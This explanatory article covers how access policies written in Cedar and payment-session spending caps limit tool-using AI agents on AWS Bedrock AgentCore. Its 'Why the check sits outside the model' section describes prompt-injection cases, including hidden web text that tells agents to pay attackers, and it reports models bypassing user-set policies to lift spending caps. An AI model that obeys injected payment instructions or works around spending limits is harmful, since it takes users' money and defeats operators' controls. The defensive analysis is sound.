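# Access policies and spending caps for AI agents that use tools: how the two limits work together

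## Tool-using agents and the two limits on what they may do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing its own steps. Many of those steps use tools, which are software outside the model, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment service. An agent with the right tools can look up an order and refund it, or buy a dataset, without a person operating it.

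The people who deploy such an agent can limit it in two ways. An access policy is a written rule that permits or forbids an action, depending on who is asking and on the details of the request. A spending cap limits the total the agent may spend, often with an expiry time after which the agent can spend nothing more. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers the two as separate services within Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents.

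### From a model's text to a tool call

A language model only produces text. AWS explains in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that the model can affect the world only through an orchestrator, which is ordinary software that reads the model's output and runs whatever tool is named in it. The resulting request, called a tool call, consists of little more than the tool's name and some inputs supplied by the model.

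The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for carrying these requests between an AI application and the programs that offer tools. It is very widely used. In July 2026, the project behind it counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives an example in which an application sends a `tools/list` request to find out which tools a server, the program that provides them, has available. The server replies with each tool's name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts, and the application makes this list available to the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends a `tools/call` request, which in the example names the tool `weather_current` and gives San Francisco and imperial units as inputs. The server runs the function and returns a line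 of text giving the weather as 68°F and partly cloudy.

A refund request would have the same form as the weather request, but with an order number and an amount instead of a city. A server can attach notes on how a tool behaves, but under the Model Context Protocol's rules for tools, applications must treat those notes as untrusted unless they trust the server. So anyone who wants stricter rules for refunds than for weather reports has to write them somewhere else.

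MCP has been stateless since the version released on 28 July 2026. Each request carries everything the server needs to process it, and the server infers nothing from earlier requests. The tool's name also appears in a header of the web request, so a machine between the agent and the server can route or refuse the call without opening the body. This suits any check that looks at one call at a time. It doesn't help enforce a limit on total spending, because a tool call alone doesn't show how much the agent has already spent, so that total has to be tracked outside the request.

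The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and use them on its own. Under the specification, a person should always be able to deny a call, and servers must control access and limit the rate of calls.

### Why the check sits outside the model

The most obvious reason to limit agents is that models make mistakes. AWS gives the example of a retailer's customer service agent that refunds too much, or looks up one customer's data while dealing with another. AWS also warns, in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, that an agent can misread a response as permission to spend, or pay twice because of an unexpected retry. An agent may also get stuck in a loop and retry a failing tool all night, even though each attempt is legitimate.

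Attackers can also misdirect an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. This works because a web page and a user's order reach the language model as the same kind of input, and models do not reliably tell commands from data. The security company Forcepoint found ten such texts on live web pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One of them contained a PayPal link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and full instructions for completing the payment. Mayur Sewani, the Forcepoint researcher, said that the damage depends on what the agent can do, and that a browsing assistant that can make payments is a better target than one that can only summarise pages.

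SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes an attack found by another security company, Zscaler. A fake website for a Python software library contained off-screen text that people would not see but agents would read. The text told agents to pay a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars, into the attacker's wallet. Zscaler then tested 26 models in a closed environment, using an agent with browsing and payment tools, and four made the payment. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but never in the amount the page requested, so there is no clear sign that an agent outside the laboratory was fooled. Most models resisted, but the risk is greater for an agent that reads thousands of pages than for a single visit. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten frontier models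 bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps in tests by Cornell Tech and Yale researchers.

A developer could put the limits in the model's instructions, but injected text can influence the model as much as those instructions do. Checks in each tool's code are more reliable, but they end up scattered over dozens of tools, which makes it hard to tell what the whole set allows. A fixed sequence of steps removes much of the uncertainty, but it also removes most of the reason for using an agent. Human approval remains useful for serious actions, though people who must approve everything get tired and stop reading the requests.

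AWS treats the model as an untrusted actor and checks its tool calls in a gateway, a server outside the agent's own code that every tool call must pass through and that can refuse it. Once an operator attaches a policy to an AgentCore gateway, the gateway blocks everything by default, and the policy allows particular calls under particular conditions. The result for a given request is the same even if the model is confused or under an attacker's control.

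AWS sells the gateway, but the reasoning behind it is much older than the product. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trace it to a principle of computer security called complete mediation, under which a system checks every protected operation. They add that agents make the principle hard to apply, because a single action can set off effects in other tools, other agents and outside services. The AWS guarantee is similarly limited, since it covers only traffic that goes through the gateway. If an agent also holds a password that lets it reach a service directly, the gateway can't control what it does there.

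### Who may do what, and how much until when

An access policy must start from a principal, which is the user, agent or service on whose authority a request is made. The same refund tool may be open to an agent acting for a supervisor and closed to one acting for a customer. Zhou and Zhang distinguish this permission from the presence of a tool. An application may list a tool to the model, and the model may be able to call it, even when the principal has no right to the result. One permission also does not imply another, so an agent that may read a document does not automatically have the right to send it to someone.

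The access policy determines whether a principal may call a particular tool with particular inputs. The spending cap determines whether enough money remains for the call and whether the time has run out. Job descriptions and company cards divide the limits in the same way in an office. A clerk whose job doesn't include ordering furniture may not order it, even with plenty of credit left on the card. An office manager who is allowed to order furniture still can't do so once the card has reached its limit or expired.

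A simple access rule allows or blocks a call regardless of how many calls the agent has already made. Under a spending cap, however, each payment reduces the amount the agent has left to spend, and once nothing is left, it can't make any more payments.

A per-call limit restricts the amount of a single tool call. It is easily confused with a spending cap, which limits the total. Under a per-call limit that forbids any order above $500, an agent could still place twenty orders of $400 each and spend $8,000. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, published in August 2026, describes a typical failure in which an agent places a series of orders, each under the approval threshold, and nothing adds them up.

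### Money paid out and the cost of running the agent

"Spending" covers two different things in discussions of agents, and a cap on one does not limit the other.

The first is money that the agent pays to others through its tools. AgentCore payments, the AWS service for this, mainly handles very small purchases, often a few cents for data, web content or the use of other companies' software. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) describes a typical purchase. The agent requests something on the web and gets back the status code 402 ("payment required"). AgentCore then pays from a digital wallet in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value) and sends the seller proof of payment. The service checks each payment against a record called a payment session, which holds the spending cap and expiry time.

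The second is the cost of running the agent itself. Providers charge for language models by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes, and an agent that reasons at length or reads long documents uses many tokens. Computing time also costs money. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), customers who commit to a baseline of processing power and memory pay for it until the session ends.

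An agent with a $5 payment cap can get stuck retrying a free tool all night, running up a bill for tokens without spending any of the $5. An agent can also easily make a large payment while using few tokens, since telling a payment tool to send $5,000 takes very few.

The two bills often go to different people. In the arrangement AWS describes, the agent buys things for an end user and pays from that user's wallet, while the developer who built the agent holds the AWS account. Since August 2026, the developer's AWS bill has also included the fee for using a Coinbase wallet with the service.

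In August 2026, AWS added rate limiting on the gateway as a separate control for running costs. An operator can limit how many requests a user makes, how many tokens a model processes for that user, and how long connections stay open. AWS includes all three because agents run up costs in different ways. A retry loop makes many requests, heavy reasoning uses many tokens, and a long research session keeps a connection open while little passes through it.

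These limits cap the rate of use, because they apply per second or per minute, though AWS presents them as cost ceilings that hold however the agent behaves. An agent that stays just under a limit of 10,000 tokens a minute will use nearly 4.8 million tokens in an eight-hour night. The limits are still far better than none, and they give a person time to notice, but they don't cap total spending as a payment session's budget does.

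The two kinds of spending overlap in one case. Some sellers now offer language models on a pay-per-use basis, and an agent can buy answers from them through AgentCore payments. The newer "upto" form of payment suits these purchases because the agent agrees to a maximum and the seller charges only for what the agent consumed. Tokens bought this way count against the agent's payment cap, but the tokens of the model that runs the agent still do not if the developer pays for that model through an ordinary account.

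### The claim that the two limits are independent

*Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* (AWS, June 2026) advises developers to put paid tools behind the gateway, where a policy controls who can call which tool with what inputs, and to use the payment service to limit how much the call can spend and for how long. AWS says the two controls give developers "orthogonal levers for tool access and spend amount".

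Calling the two controls orthogonal means that a developer can adjust either without affecting the other. Raising the spending cap from $10 to $100 should not give the agent access to new tools, and permission to use a new tool should not increase the amount the agent may spend. In a stronger sense, the word also means that each control deals only with its own subject, so access policies have nothing to do with amounts of money. That reading was already a little doubtful in June, because a policy can test the inputs of a call, and the amount is one of the inputs to a refund or purchase.

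The controls arrived as separate products, which may explain some of the confidence in the wording. AWS announced a preview of the policy service on 2 December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made it generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Developers write its rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access policies, and each request is decided independently of earlier ones. The payment service followed with a preview in May 2026 and became generally available on 18 August (*AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026).

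In August, AWS also added policies that can refer to earlier tool calls in the same session. Developers write them in Dogwood, an open-source language that builds on Cedar. AWS's documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, lists keeping a running total under a budget as one use. The policy service could now add up what an agent had spent, which only the payment service could do two months earlier, when AWS called the two limits orthogonal.

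## How a Cedar policy decides a tool call

Cedar is a small language for writing access policies. A program called an authorizer reads the policies, takes one request at a time and returns allow or deny. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe the design and the reasons for it in *Cedar*. When developers write access checks into an application's code, they can easily drop a "not" or nest two conditions wrongly. Cedar moves those checks out of the code and into rules that people can read separately.

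Every Cedar request has four parts. The principal is whoever is asking, the action is what they want to do, the resource is the thing they want to do it to, and the context holds any other details. An agent's tool call doesn't arrive in that form, so the AgentCore gateway builds the Cedar request.

### From a tool call to a Cedar request

AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a refund through this step. The agent's call carries a login token, which is a signed set of facts about the user from the company's login system. It also carries the name of the refund tool and two inputs, an order number and an amount. The gateway sorts them like this:

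| Part of the Cedar request | Where the gateway gets it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | the user's ID in the login token | `user-123` |
| Tags on the principal | the facts in the token | username `refund-agent`, role `admin` |
| Action | the name of the tool | `RefundTool___process_refund` |
| Resource | the gateway that received the call | the refund gateway |
| Context | the tool's inputs | order `12345`, amount `450` |

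The language model can't change the principal or the tags, because they come from the login system, but it does choose the inputs. This is fine for the amount because the tool receives the same number that the policy checks. If the model writes 450, the policy checks 450 and any refund is for 450.

Inputs that describe the world are less reliable. An example rule from AWS forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the model supplies that date as one of the tool's inputs. If the model gives the wrong date, by mistake or because of an injected instruction, the refund can get past the rule.

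In Cedar generally, an application can give the authorizer stored facts to check against. In the main example in Cutler and colleagues' paper, a to-do list application supplies the owner of each list. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore policies can't define new kinds of entity, so the company's orders can't be stored as entities for a policy to check. The refund tool, not the policy, still has to check that order 12345 belongs to this customer and that it cost at least $450.

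### Deciding $450 and $750

This policy lets one user make refunds under $500. It is adapted from the AWS example, with the gateway's long address shortened.

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount < 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent"
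};
```

The first word is the effect, either `permit` or `forbid`. The part in round brackets, called the scope, limits the rule to logged-in users, the refund tool and this gateway. The `when` clause adds conditions, and `&&` means all of them must hold.

For the $450 request, the scope fits, 450 is less than 500, and the username tag exists and has the right value. The permit matches, so the gateway passes the call to the refund tool.

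For the $750 request, the comparison with 500 is false, so the permit doesn't match. The gateway refuses the call because no other permit allows it. Since nothing in the policy forbids a $750 refund, a second permit could allow supervisors to refund up to $1,000 without changes to the first.

A refund of exactly $500 also fails. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the limit in its example as "$500 or less", but the code uses `<` instead of `<=`.

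How a policy expresses a limit also depends on how the tool declares its inputs. The refund tool in the AWS example takes whole numbers, so the policy can compare them with `<`. If a tool accepts fractions, AgentCore converts the amount to Cedar's decimal type. According to Cedar's documentation, decimals need `.lessThan()` instead of `<` and can have at most four digits after the point. The policy also doesn't specify a currency unit, so a limit of 500 means $5 if the tool counts in cents.

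The names in a policy must exactly match those on the gateway. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* explains that an action's name consists of the target's name (the target is the service behind the gateway), three underscores, and the tool's name. But in the worked example on the same page, the target is named `RefundTarget` in the policy and `RefundTool` on the gateway. The permit as printed could never match a call to that gateway, so even the $450 refund would fail.

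### Permits, forbids and errors

Cedar's authorizer collects every policy whose scope and conditions the request satisfies. It allows the request if these include at least one permit and no forbid, and denies it otherwise.

Cutler and colleagues proved several consequences of this rule in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. A request is denied if it matches no permit, or if it matches any forbid, even if it also matches a permit. The order of the policies doesn't matter, because the authorizer gathers all the matches before it decides. The proofs are about a model of Cedar, but people run a separate program written in Rust. The team therefore feeds random policies and requests to both and compares the answers, which has uncovered nearly two dozen bugs.

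Forbids are useful for rules that should hold regardless of what other policies allow. For emergencies, AWS suggests keeping an unconditional forbid on the refund tool ready to shut it down. While it is active, the $450 request matches both the permit and the forbid, and the gateway refuses it. Once someone removes the forbid, refunds work as before.

A forbid can have exceptions in an `unless` clause, but meeting an exception doesn't by itself allow the call. One AWS example forbids filing an insurance claim unless the claim includes a description. The forbid doesn't apply to a claim with a description, but that claim still needs a permit, so a policy set with only forbids denies everything.

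A policy can also fail with an error, for instance if it reads the `role` tag of a user who has none. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the authorizer then ignores that policy and decides with the others. This is safe for a permit, since ignoring it can only lead to fewer approvals, but dangerous for a forbid. If a forbid meant to block suspended users fails, any matching permit lets them through. A misspelled action name in a forbid has the same effect, because the rule never matches.

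AWS advises checking that a tag exists before reading it, as the refund policy does with `hasTag`. Cedar stops at the first false condition in a chain of `&&`, so it never tries to read a missing tag. A forbid policy is safer still if it forbids everyone *unless* their status tag exists and has the value "active", because it then also blocks users with no status tag.

Cedar's validator catches most of these mistakes before a policy goes live. It checks the policy against a schema that lists the available actions and the type of each input. AgentCore generates this schema from the gateway's tools. Operators can also start in `LOG_ONLY` mode, in which the gateway records each decision but lets every call through.

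The gateway also applies the policies when an agent requests the list of available tools. It leaves out any tool that the current rules would always deny to this user, whatever the inputs. The refund tool would therefore be listed only for an agent working for `refund-agent`, because the rules allow that user to refund some amounts.

### What Cedar leaves out, and what analysis can prove

Cedar has no general loops, so a policy can test whether a list contains an item but can't repeat a calculation until a condition is met. Cedar also has no side effects, so a policy can't send a message, write to a file or change a value that another policy will read.

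Cedar has no general loops, so every decision is certain to finish. Its policies have no side effects, so they can run in any order and the same request always gets the same answer. In Cutler and colleagues' test on a file-sharing application modelled on Google Drive, the median decision took 4 to 5 microseconds as the number of users and documents grew tenfold.

More importantly, software can analyse Cedar policies without running them. Each policy amounts to a fixed logical condition, and Cedar's tools can translate it into a formula for an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. To compare an old policy set with a new one, the tool uses the solver to look for a request that one set allows and the other denies. The solver either finds one, which gives the policy author a concrete example of the difference, or proves that the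 two sets give the same answer to every possible request.

The solver checks every amount, user and tool at once, while testing $450 and $750 checks only those two amounts. Cutler and colleagues designed the translation so that the solver reports all real differences and no false ones. In their tests, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

AWS gives several examples of errors this analysis finds. One is a permit that can never match because someone wrote "and" instead of "or", so it requires a customer to be in both the Gold and the Platinum tier. Another is a discount rule that always matches because it covers orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items. A third is a permit for Gold customers' refunds under $100 that has no effect because a forbid elsewhere blocks Gold and Platinum refunds under $500.

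Adding a condition to a policy can make it more permissive. For example, an old rule on bulk discounts excluded limited-edition products, and an update excludes them only when the order is for more than 200 items. The new condition narrows the exclusion, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule refused. AgentCore checks policies for logical errors when an operator attaches them to a gateway, and the operation fails if AgentCore finds any. The tool for comparing versions is open source.

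These proofs are about single requests. The solver can prove that the refund policy never allows a refund of $500 or more in one call, but it can't prove anything about the day's total, because the total isn't part of any request.

Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, is more flexible than Cedar but harder to analyze. It is a general policy language that lets authors write recursive rules and define their own ways of combining them. It has no built-in notion of allow or deny. A Rego policy can also fetch data from another service while it decides, so it could look up how much an agent has already spent. The decision would then depend on that service, and the same request could be allowed in the morning and denied in the afternoon. Cutler and colleagues add that Rego's worst-case running time is exponential, and that a tool to compare policies would be hard to build because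 no general method can decide whether two programs in Rego's family of languages are equivalent.

Cutler and colleagues also found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three sample applications. Most of the researchers worked at AWS, which makes Cedar, and all three applications rely on groups within groups, which Cedar handles natively and Rego has to compute. The difference hardly matters for AI agents, because Rego's median time on the largest file-sharing test was 676 microseconds, far less than a language model takes to write a tool call. The ability to analyse policies is a much better reason to choose Cedar.

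### One hundred refunds of $450

Suppose the agent gets stuck in a loop and sends the $450 refund one hundred times. Each call produces a Cedar request with the same user, tool and amount. The permit matches each time, so the gateway follows the policy correctly when it allows all one hundred refunds, which total $45,000.

Because Cedar is stateless, lowering the limit to $100 wouldn't prevent the same losses; they would only take more calls. An agent that is refused a $750 refund could also send two refunds of $375. It doesn't need to be malicious to do this, because people want agents to find other ways to finish a task.

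An application that uses Cedar directly could keep a running total of spending and pass it in with each request. A policy could then add the new amount and compare the sum with a limit. This doesn't work in plain Cedar on AgentCore, because apart from the time, the context contains only the tool's inputs, which the model fills in. A "spent so far" input would therefore come from the model that the limit is meant to restrain. AgentCore's solution is Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier calls.

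A policy can refer to the current time, although this isn't a form of memory. AWS's *時間型政策支援*, the Chinese edition of its guide to time-based policies, explains that the gateway supplies the time as `context.system.now`. One example permits refunds only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., and another gives the permission an expiry date by allowing refunds only during January 2025.

The current time is a value in the request. *datetime extension*, the proposal for adding dates and times to Cedar, also assumes that the application supplies it. The authorizer compares the time with the hours in the rule and then discards it, so a rule that allows one refund at 10 a.m. also allows one hundred. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, rules about the time of day can be written in plain Cedar, but rules about earlier calls need Dogwood.

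Rules based on the time of day have to use UTC, because AgentCore doesn't convert time zones. Office hours in New York run from 14:00 to 22:00 UTC in winter and from 13:00 to 21:00 UTC in summer, so a rule written for them in January is an hour off in July.

### Policies written from plain English

Many people who know what an agent should be allowed to do can't write Cedar, so AWS lets them describe a rule in English and has a language model translate it. The service checks the result against the schema, uses the analysis to find rules that allow everything or nothing, and returns any errors to the model for correction. AWS reports that this loop makes the policies significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

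These checks find broken policies, but none of them would catch a working policy that means something different from the English, such as the one that uses `< 500` for "$500 or less".

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) give a more serious example in *RAISE*. A company wants its finance managers to make payments only during business hours. Invoices must be approved first, unless the manager is on the company network. The obvious translation into Cedar has one permit for approved invoices during business hours and another for requests from the company network. This policy is valid and reads well, but the second permit has no time condition. It therefore allows payments at midnight, even though the network exception was meant to waive only the approval requirement.

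Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, try to settle what the requirements mean before any policy is written. Their system splits the requirements into single sentences, and a model translates each one into a small Cedar condition. A person or another model sees each condition next to its English source and approves or rejects it. The system then combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling is the most that it may allow. In the refund example, both would be refunds under $500 by the one named user.

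A model writes the full policy only after this. The solver checks the policy against each floor and ceiling. If a check fails, the model receives an example request and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. The model can't change the floors or ceilings to make the checks easier to pass.

Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 English requirements, each with a reference policy. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, or 89%. When the same model wrote the policy directly, it matched the reference in 132 cases, or 66%. Three AutoCedar runs didn't finish. In the other 19 failures, the policy met its floors and ceilings, but the floors and ceilings were wrong. In 17 of those cases, the floor included requests that the reference denied, so the policy was too permissive.

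In another test, the system had to write the schema as well, from real requirements documents for a university, a conference and a healthcare system. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of 316 sample requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation's schemas could express 253, and its policies decided 109 of those correctly. Nearly all of its errors came from the healthcare documents, and on the other two sets it was right on 58 of 64.

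The 89% is probably a little high, because a language model wrote the English in the 200 cases from structured specifications, and Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that it is more explicit than real requirements. They also haven't yet tested the system with human reviewers, who would have to catch a wrong floor.

Zhou and colleagues ask whether a model can learn to write correct policies in one attempt, without a solver to correct it. Their 375 test cases use floors and ceilings generated by AutoCedar. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 98% of cases but met every check in only 33.6%. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time and met every check in 30.7%. The study shares three authors with the AutoCedar study but used different models and requirements, so these figures can't be compared with the 66% that the AutoCedar study reports for direct generation. Both studies show that valid Cedar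 policies are often incorrect.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model with 9 billion parameters on verified policies, which raised its score from 2.7% to 42.9%. They then trained it further on cases where all its attempts had failed, using the solver's counterexamples as hints, and it reached 46.9%. A 27-billion-parameter model reached 48%. The trained models still got more than half of the policies wrong, even though the test cases came from the same 44 subject areas as the training data, which favoured them.

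In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) generate Cedar policies from an agent's existing instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents. One model writes the Cedar rules, fixed checks look for errors and contradictions, and another model judges whether the rules match the text. They applied this method to an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. An earlier team had coded 23 of those rules by hand, and the automatic version covered more.

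Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs through the new policies. In ordinary tasks, the policies blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, most often because the agent hadn't asked for confirmation or hadn't restated which patient it was dealing with. These may well be real violations of the 88 rules, but a policy that blocked every change would have scored slightly higher, and the study didn't measure whether the agents could still do their work. Based on their own field testing, Mondl and colleagues report that policies are often too strict and warn that developers may respond by turning them off.

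## How a spending cap and an expiry time are enforced

A spending cap, unlike a plain Cedar policy, depends on a record of earlier payments. A service has to check that record before each new payment and update it afterwards. In AgentCore, the record is the payment session. The session counts only payments made through AgentCore payments, so it wouldn't have stopped the hundred $450 refunds, which are made through the retailer's own refund tool.

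### What a payment session holds

In the example in AWS's *Create a payment session*, one user's session has a $100 spending cap and expires after 60 minutes. The developer's application creates the session and passes its ID to the agent at the start of the task. The agent can look up how much money and time it has left, but it can't change either limit.

AWS's *CreatePaymentSession* requires developers to set an expiry time between 15 minutes and 8 hours, but makes the spending limit optional. Without a spending limit, a session restricts only how long the agent can make payments, and an agent stuck in a loop can spend a lot in 15 minutes.

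The spending limit applies to a session's total spending. A session has no setting for the largest individual payment, so one $100 purchase can use up a $100 limit. A developer who wants to prevent that needs a per-call limit outside the session settings.

Once the session expires, AgentCore refuses further payments, even if some of the budget is left. This helps when a task has finished but a forgotten process, or an agent following injected instructions, still has the session ID. The expiry time doesn't limit how fast an agent spends, so an agent can spend the whole $100 in the first minute. Expiry also doesn't cancel a payment that AgentCore has already signed, because the agent has the proof and can still give it to the seller.

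### From a price to a signed payment

The "payment required" exchange behind many AgentCore purchases follows an open protocol called x402. The seller replies with a price and the forms of payment it accepts, and the agent's software repeats the request with a signed payment attached (Stantchev, 2026, *Hardening x402*). A separate service called a facilitator checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain. According to Cloudflare, whose network many sellers use, the facilitator never holds the money.

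AgentCore checks the budget after the seller names a price and before the wallet provider signs the payment. According to an AWS article republished as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Technical deep dive* (2026), the service first reserves the money by deducting the price from the available budget, then has the wallet provider sign the payment. The service makes the deduction permanent if signing succeeds and reverses it if signing fails.

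The article's example is a research assistant with a $10 session. It buys financial data for $0.50, a supply-chain report for $1.20 and a set of industry benchmarks for $0.80. Suppose the signing of the last payment fails once before it succeeds:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts | $0.00 | $0.00 | $10.00 |
| Agent has bought the financial data | $0.50 | $0.00 | $9.50 |
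| Service reserves money for the report | $0.50 | $1.20 | $8.30 |
| Signing succeeds | $1.70 | $0.00 | $8.30 |
| Service reserves money for the benchmarks | $1.70 | $0.80 | $7.50 |
| Signing fails | $1.70 | $0.00 | $8.30 |
| Second attempt succeeds | $2.50 | $0.00 | $7.50 |

The service deducts first because an agent can make several payments at once. AWS mentions a travel agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car in parallel. If the service checked two $6 purchases against a $10 balance before deducting either, both would go through and the agent would spend $12. AgentCore therefore checks and deducts in one indivisible step. The first purchase leaves $4, and the service refuses the second.

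A payment counts as successful once AgentCore has produced the signed proof. `PROOF_GENERATED` is the only status listed in AWS's *ProcessPayment*, and it comes before the seller has delivered anything. If the seller takes the money and sends back a useless file, the budget stays reduced. This is correct for a cap, since the money has been spent, but it means the session's spending total includes payments for purchases that didn't work.

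The application can attach a unique token to each payment request. If the connection drops, it can retry the request with the same token so that AgentCore treats it as the same payment. This keeps the software from accidentally paying twice. It doesn't stop a model from buying the same report again, because the application would normally give the new purchase a new token.

### Fixed prices and "upto" prices

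Under x402's "exact" scheme, the seller names a fixed price, and the amount is final when the agent's side signs. All the purchases in the table work like this. The budget check is easy because the amount reserved is also the amount paid.

Under the "upto" scheme, which AgentCore has supported since August 2026, the buyer signs for a maximum amount, and the facilitator transfers the actual charge once the seller has done the work. In an example from Base, a blockchain network that carries x402 payments, the buyer authorises up to $0.10 but pays only $0.04, the price of the service it used.

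AgentCore has to approve or refuse a payment before the final charge is set. If it deducted only the expected $0.04, the seller could still charge $0.10, and enough such payments would take the session over its cap. Deducting the full $0.10 avoids this. An agent with $0.25 left could then make two of these calls before the service refused the third, although three calls at $0.04 would cost only $0.12.

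The service could make room for the third call by returning the unused $0.06 after each payment, but it would first need the amount the seller charged. AWS announced support for "upto" without specifying which amount finally counts against a session's cap. Developers who depend on "upto" should test this and, until they have, plan as if every call costs its maximum.

### Checking before the call and checking after it

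The general rule for a cap that holds is:

**spent + reserved + largest possible charge ≤ cap**

"Spent" covers finished payments, "reserved" covers payments still in progress, and the third term is the most the new call could cost. If the sum is above the cap, the service refuses the call.

When the service approves a call, it adds the largest possible charge to the reserved amount. When the call finishes, the service removes that reservation and adds the actual charge to the spent amount. Since the actual charge is never larger than the reservation, the total of the spent and reserved amounts can't rise at this step. That total was within the cap when the service approved the call, so it stays within the cap.

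Many systems use a weaker rule. They allow a call if the amount already spent is below the cap, then add the call's cost afterwards. For example, if the cap is $10 and calls usually cost $0.30 but can cost up to $1, a system that has spent $9.80 allows another call, which can bring the total to $10.80. If ten calls start at the same moment, the system checks each one against the same $9.80, and the total can reach $19.80.

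With a reservation, the system would refuse the call at $9.80, because $9.80 plus $1 is more than $10. It would also refuse a call after $9.10 had been spent, even though three more calls at the usual $0.30 would have brought the total to exactly $10. This stricter rule stops the agent early, with money left that it could probably have used.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested both rules on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with its model costs capped at two cents. Two existing tools that track dollars but check after each call exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs. Khan's own software, which reserves the largest possible charge before each call, never exceeded it. Three popular agent frameworks that limit the number of steps also exceeded the cap every time, which is less surprising because the cost of a step can vary widely.

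Each set of 30 runs is closer to a single observation, because Khan had set the model to answer almost identically each time. Better evidence comes from a second test with more varied answers, in which Khan's software never exceeded the cap in 160 runs. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate did as well as the full system. So the reservation is what matters here, and Khan's more elaborate budget object is useful only when several agents share a budget.

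Khan also measured how much of the cap this caution leaves unused. In one run, an agent had 40 tasks and a five-cent cap. The software served 22 tasks, refused 18 and stopped at 4.04 cents. The average task had cost about 0.18 cents, so the 0.96 cents left over would have paid for about five more. The software couldn't allow them because it was reserving about one cent per task, over five times the actual cost.

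Better estimates bring the reserved amount closer to the actual cost. A version that adjusts its estimates as it goes reserved about twice the actual cost in the median case. Counting the tokens exactly before each call brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Most developers would probably accept the cruder estimate, since they can raise the cap a little and keep the speed.

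The rule also fails if the actual charge can exceed the "largest possible charge". Khan's method relies on the model provider to respect a limit on the length of the answer. With reasoning models, providers may also charge for hidden reasoning that this limit doesn't cover, and early attempts to allow for it were wrong by a factor of ten. Khan therefore recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main limit for these models. An x402 purchase doesn't have this problem because the buyer signs for a maximum amount and the seller can't collect more.

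### Sixty-three budget overruns

*Token Budgets* catalogues budget overruns in its first half and presents Khan's software in its second. Khan collected the overruns from public bug reports on GitHub, searching 21 agent projects for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit". The search produced 167 candidates, and Khan kept 110 of them.

Sixty-three of those 110 are confirmed overruns that users reported. In another 28, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. Fourteen are requests for such a control, and five are unclear. The total is therefore not a count of people who lost money.

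The losses were mostly small for a company but unpleasant for an individual. The largest was about $2,150 of unintended spending reported by one user, which is most of the catalogue's total. Another user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop. One report describes a single model call of up to two million tokens, made by a component that kept notes on the agent's work.

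Khan sorted all 110 cases by cause:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that the software failed to show or count properly | 22 |
| Growing amounts of text sent to the model | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No working budget control | 12 |
| Agents handing work to several others at once | 11 |
| Settings that never reached the model provider | 6 |
| Images and other media that used far more tokens than expected | 6 |

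These counts are rough. A second person sorted the same cases independently, and the two people agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). They agreed much more on whether a case was a bug or a feature request (0.84).

The catalogue also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for them specifically. As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without first searching for budget problems, and found relevant reports in 12. Only one person read those reports, and many of the readings were incomplete, but the result is still decent evidence that the problem isn't confined to a few badly written projects.

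A reserving cap would have limited the loss in nearly all of these cases, whatever the cause. It wouldn't have fixed the retry loop, but it would have stopped it when the budget ran out. A limit on steps would also have caught many loops, but not the two-million-token call, which was a single step. An alert would have helped only if someone had read it in time.

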